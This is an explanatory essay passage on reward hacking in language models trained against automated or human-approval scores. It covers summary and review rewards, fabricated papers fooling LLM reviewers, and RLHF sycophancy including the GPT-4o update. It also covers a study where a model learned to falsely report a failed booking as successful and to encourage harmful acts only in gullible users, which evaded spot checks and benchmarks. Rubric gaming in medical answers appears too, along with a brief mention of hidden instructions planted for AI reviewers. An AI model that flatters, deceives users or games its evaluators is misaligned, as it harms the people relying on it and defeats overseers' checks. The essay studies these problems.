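Length remains a concern as well. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to condense an AI agent's past work so that the agent can use the summary as memory. An LLM judge compares hidden parts of the history with reconstructions of them. It scores recall, the share of the original content recovered, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward is

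reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

where λ sets the price of length. Without the last term, a policy could gain by preserving nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of a summary. If λ is 0.5 and the maximum is 1,000 tokens, 100 extra tokens cost 0.05 points, so they are worth adding only if they raise the average by more than that. Someone still has to choose λ, and with it how much detail a summary should keep.

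Obvious failures also still occur. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned from a teacher model and sometimes repeated phrases or invented content. The teacher still scored these outputs highly. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of the model's summaries and trained the model on those choices. They report that this reduced the invented content. GPT-4.1 helped because it didn't overrate the same outputs as the teacher, but a policy trained on its choices could learn to exploit its biases instead.

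Training against an automatic score doesn't always produce visible gaming. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a check for one feared kind, models stuffing summaries with topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no excessive repetition of such words, which the paper attributes partly to a penalty on length. If their reading was reliable, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, the usual upper bound when a sample of 200 contains no cases. The check provides little evidence about other kinds of gaming, since the researchers were looking for one they had anticipated.

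### Training a model to write peer reviews

In peer review, researchers read a colleague's paper before publication, point out its flaws and usually recommend whether to accept it. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), models trained to imitate example reviews mainly learn style and structure, so developers have turned to reinforcement learning in the hope of getting more insightful criticism. This training requires a score for how insightful a review is.

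Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, built a reward from parts that a computer can count. One model labels each sentence of a review for eight kinds of content, including criticism, praise, examples and suggestions. The reward adds the share of sentences that contain each kind to the review's METEOR score, which measures word overlap with the paper under review. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward.

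The trained model earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. This is weak evidence that its reviews are better, because it was trained on that reward. A sentence counts as criticism whether or not the flaw it describes is real. A sentence can also count under several headings at once, so a model can earn more reward by covering more headings in each sentence.

The project aimed to correct the shallowness and excessive praise of earlier AI reviewers. But praise was one of the eight rewarded categories, and in a comparison with human reviewers and other systems, this model scored highest for both praise (0.466) and criticism (0.273). Some of that praise may be harmless politeness, such as calling a paper well written before raising an objection, but nothing in the reward discouraged praise.

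A second version used weights based on people's choices between pairs of reviews. The fitted weights gave METEOR 8.67 of the 9 available points and criticism 0.01, though the exact values are unreliable because there were few votes. Taechoyotin and Acuna suspect that people see criticism as negative even though guidelines for reviewers encourage it. With these weights, the policy could raise its reward by repeating the paper's own vocabulary, and its reviews became "too long and redundant" and hard to understand as a whole. The researchers noticed these problems by reading the reviews and judged the equally weighted version better, but they acknowledge that experts should compare the reviews without knowing who wrote them.

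Other projects have found similar problems with form. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) criticises AI reviews that list generic strengths and weaknesses, and notes that listing more weaknesses doesn't make a review better. *ActReview* (2026) points out that a generic rubric may reward any call for "additional experiments" without establishing which experiment the paper needs. A policy could give that advice for almost every paper. *REM-CTX* (2026) includes a reward component for writing out reasoning before the review, weighted the same as each component that assesses the review itself. A policy can earn that part of the reward without identifying any flaws in the paper.

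Some systems measure how closely a model's numerical score for a paper matches human reviewers' scores, instead of judging the text of the model's review. This is easy to calculate, but a model could predict the score correctly and still give bad reasons for it. The human scores are also noisy. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.14 between two human reviewers' scores for the same paper, across 500 conference submissions.

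### Papers written to please an automated reviewer

A writer can also game a review score by tailoring a paper to an automated reviewer. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It invented the data, drew the graphs and used one or more of five strategies to make the results convincing. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers, and their average score decided acceptance.

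The team set the acceptance threshold using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. A threshold of 7 came closest to matching the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. At a lower threshold of 6.67, a real paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by the human reviewers. GPT-5 also checked whether any of the automated reviews raised concerns about integrity.

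| Strategy in the fabricated papers | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

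Even the least successful strategy got fabricated papers accepted about as often as ICLR accepts real ones. The experiments never took place, so calling this gaming doesn't depend on anyone's taste, as it does in most suspected cases. It is less clear how much each strategy contributed, because every fabricated paper used at least one, which left no baseline for comparison.

Reviewer models often raised concerns about a paper and still gave it an acceptance-level score. o3 did this in 26% to 52% of the reviews where it raised a concern, depending on the strategy. o4-mini did it in 100% of such reviews under three of the strategies, but it raised concerns so rarely that this figure is based on very few papers. A developer who trained a policy on the scores alone would lose the warnings in the review text.

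Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the higher bar also rose, from 28% to 44%, though some of the additional acceptances may have been of real papers. The models correctly distinguished real from fabricated papers between 45% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When o3's only task was to detect fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of fabrication.

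These reviewers are older models, and newer ones may do better, especially if they can search the literature or run code. But GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers and wasn't trained against them. A policy that received their scores could learn which features of a paper these reviewers reward.

Authors can also try to influence an automated reviewer with text meant only for it. Jiang and colleagues cite reports from 2025 of hidden instructions in real preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They excluded this tactic from their experiment, so their acceptance rates don't measure how well it works. Hidden instructions leave the research unchanged, so any increase in the score they cause is bias. They may also be one of the easier forms of gaming to catch, since a search of the document's full text can expose an instruction that a human reader would miss.

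All of these experiments concern scientific papers, and the results may not carry over to consumer reviews.

### Checking a summary and checking a review

A reader who suspects gaming in a summary can start by checking it against the source text. A glance at the article shows that Button never started the race. Omissions are harder to check, but the reader can still find the missing material and then argue about whether it mattered.

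A review can't be checked in this way, because much of its value lies in claims that can't be verified from the paper alone. Suppose a reviewer objects that a method's advantage would vanish with more training data. The objection sounds equally plausible whether it is right or wrong. If the paper reports no experiment with more data, an expert has to judge whether the objection is right, or someone has to run the experiment.

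Checking every criticism in a review would also not reveal a serious flaw that the reviewer missed. Evaluators can test for this with deliberately flawed papers. If they hide a gap in a proof, they know where it is and can count how many reviews find it. This is stricter than counting concerns, since a reviewer can raise a concern about a paper without having found the gap.

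## What does gaming look like in advice?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister has no source text to check the reply against and usually no expert to ask. The chatbot gets only the user's side of the story, and a reply that takes that side is pleasant to read. The user rates the reply within seconds, and the training data never includes whether the user and their sister are still speaking a year later.

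A policy can therefore raise its score by writing what people want to hear, which is a form of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A user who is right should still be told so. Sycophancy can also contradict the user's literal words. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you". The paper calls this social sycophancy because the reply endorses the person more than any particular claim.

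### How approval becomes reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on human choices makes a model more sycophantic. When a user states a false belief, light training makes agreement more common if replies that agree score higher on average than replies that correct the mistake.

Their idealised version of training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they total 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 41%, and β = 2 raises it to 54%. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, β = 1 would raise the rate to 1.6%.

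Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.5 means that raters chose the agreeing reply over the correction 62% of the time. But training doesn't always favour agreement when raters choose it most of the time, because the formula gives lopsided choices more weight. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs, and prefer the correction 99% of the time in a tenth pair. The average gap is then about −0.09, so training would slightly favour corrections.

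Shapira and colleagues tested how often public preference models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with the preference models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These questions have known answers, though, and replies to a question about a family quarrel would be much harder to sort into agreeing and correcting.

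Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since a rater who holds the mistaken belief may prefer replies that confirm it. They didn't test this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used an LLM judge to measure how agreeable the replies were in three collections of reply pairs that people had chosen between. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

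| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where real users strongly favoured agreeable replies to invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits the conjecture, but the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

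An LLM judge's instructions can reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness, selected as likely to favour sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, small Llama models trained with these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics for the opposite values. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values, while 20 randomly chosen values produced no consistent effect.

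People don't always like replies that score well with an LLM judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict the next line of a conversation, using an LLM judge to compare its attempts with the real line. The judge's scores rose as the replies became wordy and full of needless affirmation. Two annotators then compared 100 of these replies with what people had actually said, and the model never won, though it had won 36.5% of the time before training.

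Showing that a model became sycophantic by gaming approval requires a measurement from before the training in question, because the sycophancy may already have been there. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of three open models. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the result may not hold for a model that keeps writing new replies and receiving new ratings during training.

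### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had such a before-and-after comparison when it updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

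OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, newer data, and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

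Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

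The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks. If flattery earned undeserved clicks in training, it would earn them in the test too. The expert testers had only their impressions to go on, but they weren't judging replies about their own troubles.

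OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of those problems is only qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. The company published no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

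### Flattery aimed at a few users

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice, as OpenAI's users did within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already found that gaming can be harder to spot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

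In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users tended to disapprove when it admitted this. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team also tried a mixture of users. In the most extreme version, only 2% of them were "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't say that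 anyone was gullible.

Spot checks can miss behaviour this selective. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Existing tests were no better at detecting the gaming. The team ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, and scores often stayed the same even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. The therapist model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved some models' benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting.

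LLM judges caught some of the gaming. GPT-4o-mini could recognise the open encouragement in the therapy conversations, but it sometimes missed subtler manipulation. When the team used it to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the policy stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Using a judge also requires access to conversations like those used in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

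All the users were simulated, and the team wrote some of them to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what a policy can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them.

#### What researchers have found since

Later evidence from real users makes the ratings look more realistic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

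This suggests that training on these clicks without other safeguards would reward some of the replies a developer most wants to avoid. It doesn't show that Claude learned to target anyone.

Other recent work shows that models adjust their agreement to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model. The increase averaged 7.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

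The models also agreed more with writers who seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of those writers' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from writers who seemed open to disagreement. The study tested finished models on invented users, so it can't establish whether training on approval caused this pattern. It does show that an average score can hide large differences between users, as it did for Williams and colleagues. Overall rates also varied between models, from 0.2% to 47.9% without a profile.

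### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues compared the advice of 11 models with advice from people. An LLM judge marked whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is

endorsements / (endorsements + explicit refusals to endorse)

On general advice questions, human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, or 48 percentage points more. The paper's headline figure, that AI endorsed users "49% more often", therefore seems to mean percentage points, so the relative difference would be much larger than 49%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the paper's chart the same way and puts individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

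The formula leaves out answers that take no clear position, which removed about 70% of a typical model's answers to the general questions. Cheng and colleagues report in the 2025 preprint of the same paper that models still endorsed users far more than people did when they counted those answers in other ways. The human answers came from newspaper-style advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and strangers online may be blunter than friends.

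The team also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. The table gives the change in average ratings for the supportive version relative to the critical one.

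| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People who had read a supportive reply were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in a letter to the other person (50% versus 75%).

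The 9% is the worrying figure for anyone who trains on ratings. In the live chat it was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but under GRPO a consistent advantage of that size for taking the user's side would repeatedly push a policy in that direction.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot that told them they were immoral. They measured participants' intentions immediately afterwards, and all participants lived in the United States. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on that point, because the forum had already judged the writer to be wrong.

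### Is pleasing the user the goal?

Someone could accept these results and still deny that they show gaming. People ask for advice partly to feel better. If they rate the flattering reply higher, trust it more and want to come back, perhaps it is the better reply and its higher score reflects its quality.

Comfort is the right response to some requests. A person who can no longer change a decision may want nothing else, and comforting them isn't sycophantic under the definition that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use. But a rating is poor evidence of quality if the person would withdraw it after learning what the reply left out. The clearest case is the failed booking, where the traveller approves because the chatbot says the ticket is booked, but would be unlikely to approve after finding out that it wasn't.

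Personal advice can go wrong in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and often regretted it immediately. The users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The objection fails by its own standard here, because the users themselves rejected the advice. However, the regrets and the above-average approval rates come from different sets of conversations, so they don't prove that the same people approved of a reply and then regretted it.

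Waiting for people to regret their actions would miss other cases. In another group of about 50, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that Claude had validated, and acted on them. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended, so their later ratings might be as high as their first.

For these people, the relevant standard is the rating they would give if they knew the facts. This standard is easier to abuse, because a critic can call any rating uninformed. Asking experts may not settle the matter, since even psychiatrists can disagree about what a good reply is. The charge of gaming is strongest when the critic can name the fact the rater was missing, such as the failed booking or the other person's side of a quarrel.

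Users may not notice when advice leaves something out. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants described the supportive chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. They gave their ratings before learning that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. A second rating, either after they learned this or a month later, would have shown whether their judgments changed.

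## How can a rubric score rise while the answers get worse?

A developer worried about flattery could score replies with a rubric, which lists what a good reply must contain, instead of asking whether people like them. Medical questions seem to suit rubrics because doctors agree on many of the facts an answer should include. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on such rubrics and found two ways this can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important.

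### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight, w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer and to 0 if it isn't. The score is

reward = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

which always falls between 0 and 1.

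Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a headache, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol and tells the person to check the dose with a pharmacist | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 |

One answer warns about ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but doesn't mention a pharmacist or aspirin. It gets 5 points for the warning, none for the second criterion because it meets only half of it, and 2 for not recommending aspirin. Its reward is therefore 7/10, or 0.7.

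A careless judge might see the word "paracetamol" and credit the second criterion, which would raise the reward to 1.0 without any change in the answer. Or the policy might earn 1.0 fairly by adding the advice about the pharmacist, but also add a page of general headache tips and a false claim that skipping a dose of warfarin makes ibuprofen safe. A perfect judge of this rubric would still give that answer 1.0, because no criterion covers padding or that mistake.

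### When the judge credits something that isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but were not used in training.

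Every 25 training steps, the team looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a policy gains credit for four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three reference judges reject the criterion worth 3 and one of those worth 1, so the exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The criterion worth 5 doesn't count as exploited because only two of the judges reject it.

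| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with reference judges on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

Any judge makes some random mistakes, so a rate above zero doesn't prove gaming. The rate can also rise just because real improvements run out while the mistakes continue. The rewards are better evidence of gaming. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the training judge's reward kept rising sharply after the reference judges' reward had levelled off, which random mistakes alone wouldn't explain. Using larger policies didn't prevent the rise in the rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in medicine, the rate for models of 14 and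 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

The lower rates with GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because the reference judges may sometimes be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria as met or not met. On a 0-to-100 measure of agreement with the experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the three reference judges scored 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B therefore matched the experts about as well as the reference judges did. The team calls its exploitation rates a lower bound because a criterion counts only if all three reference judges reject it, but that holds only if the three don't make the same mistakes.

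#### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The four runs produced 53,447 mistaken credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Partly met compound criteria (36.0%).** A criterion requires an answer to recommend a blood test and explain why it is needed. The answer only recommends the test, but the judge credits the criterion.
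- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** A criterion requires the answer to say that a child's rash isn't contagious. The answer says the child can go back to school, and the judge fills in the rest.
- **Loose topical matching (29.4%).** A criterion requires advice not to drink tea with iron tablets. The answer says that diet affects iron levels, and the judge accepts this because it is on the right topic.

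The most common error was passing a criterion that was only partly met, even though the grading instructions explicitly required the judge to fail it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that these errors reflect basic weaknesses of rubric grading. The similarity may be partly artificial, though, because the same two models described and sorted every error.

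All three kinds reward answers that nearly meet a criterion, which may make them easy for a policy to learn. In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues planted a known bonus in the judge and found that gaming began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the medical runs, gaming began at step 68 for a feature slightly more common in good answers, but not until step 460 for one much more common in poor answers. Answers that meet half of a criterion are probably better than answers that ignore it, so training would reinforce meeting criteria halfway from the start.

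#### A check with another rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. A separate warning measure, computed from the model's own word probabilities, stopped improving at about the same time. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

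The second model improved according to HealthBench's criteria. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may miss the same things the training rubrics miss.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To look for such omissions, the team had the reference judges compare answers from the untrained medical model and the model trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Leaving out ties, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of 432 questions.

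Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Using GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge instead of GPT-4o-mini roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even with this better judge, the trained science model won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

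The rubric-free judges were still told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises the kind of answer the training produced. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, not the share of claims that were wrong, and ran from 7 for no errors to 1 for five or more. A longer answer could therefore score lower even if its claims were just as reliable.

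A different judge can reach the opposite verdict. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with another policy and other rubric-free instructions, using 300 pairs of answers in each subject. The table leaves out ties and cases where a judge's preference changed with the order of the answers.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: untrained / trained preferred | GPT-5.6-luna: untrained / trained preferred |
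|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 136 / 71 | 229 / 16 |
| Science | 3 / 262 | 151 / 15 |
| Writing | 0 / 292 | 4 / 266 |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, which supports the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues. In science they disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently treated the trained model's extra completeness as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

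### Rewards for adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal in medicine comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require the answer to avoid something or be free of errors, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. All the weights are positive, so an answer earns points for meeting an absence criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". The imbalance is understandable, since it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone.

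During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4% of criteria met. Yet the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before, so the extra disclaimers apparently did little to improve safety.

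The team also compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, and writing more is often the easiest way to cover them. Longer answers to a given question scored higher with all six judges. But a comparison between models casts doubt on the idea that the judges simply preferred length. One group of models wrote answers of about 230 characters and another wrote about 520, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868.

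Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for this explanation is correlational. Presence scores, length and errors all rose over the same training run, and the team didn't train a comparison model on more balanced rubrics. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across repeated runs. The reference judges are language models that may share blind spots. Experts checked how well these judges apply individual criteria, but nobody asked doctors which model's answers were better overall.

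### Later tests of the explanation

Two later papers tested changes to the reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started from the same Qwen model and medical rubrics but used a different training judge. With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained one when they were judged without a rubric, and its answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. When asked whether allergies could cause a cough and whether there was a medicine for it, the trained model recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times and signed off as "Qwen" three times, starting again after each sign-off.

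Ryu and colleagues found that raising the low weight on absence criteria increased the win rate only to 8.5%, so the low weight was not the whole problem. Adding two general criteria against padding and errors brought the win rate to 4.3%. It rose to 68.0% when they split each answer into sentences, measured the share that were both necessary and correct, and combined this share with the rubric score.

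The difference may come from how each reward treats partial improvement. If an answer contains twenty unnecessary sentences, removing one earns no credit under a yes-or-no criterion against padding, but it slightly raises the share of necessary sentences. However, the judge that decided the win rate also favored concise, accurate answers, so the new reward trained the model for much of what that judge rewarded.

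*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mostly to adding up the criteria, which lets an answer that misses the key advice make up the points elsewhere. The paper measured this by editing the untrained model's medical answers. Naming another checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper then reports training a 4-billion-parameter model under several rewards, with three seeds for each. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's full rubrics, and appropriateness is its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria. The model did not train on either.

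| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a tighter limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

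New weights and shorter answers barely affected appropriateness. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss. That is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but most of the loss remained. The size of the loss depends on the judge. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points as scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge used in the table, but by 8.2 points as scored by Doubao-lite.

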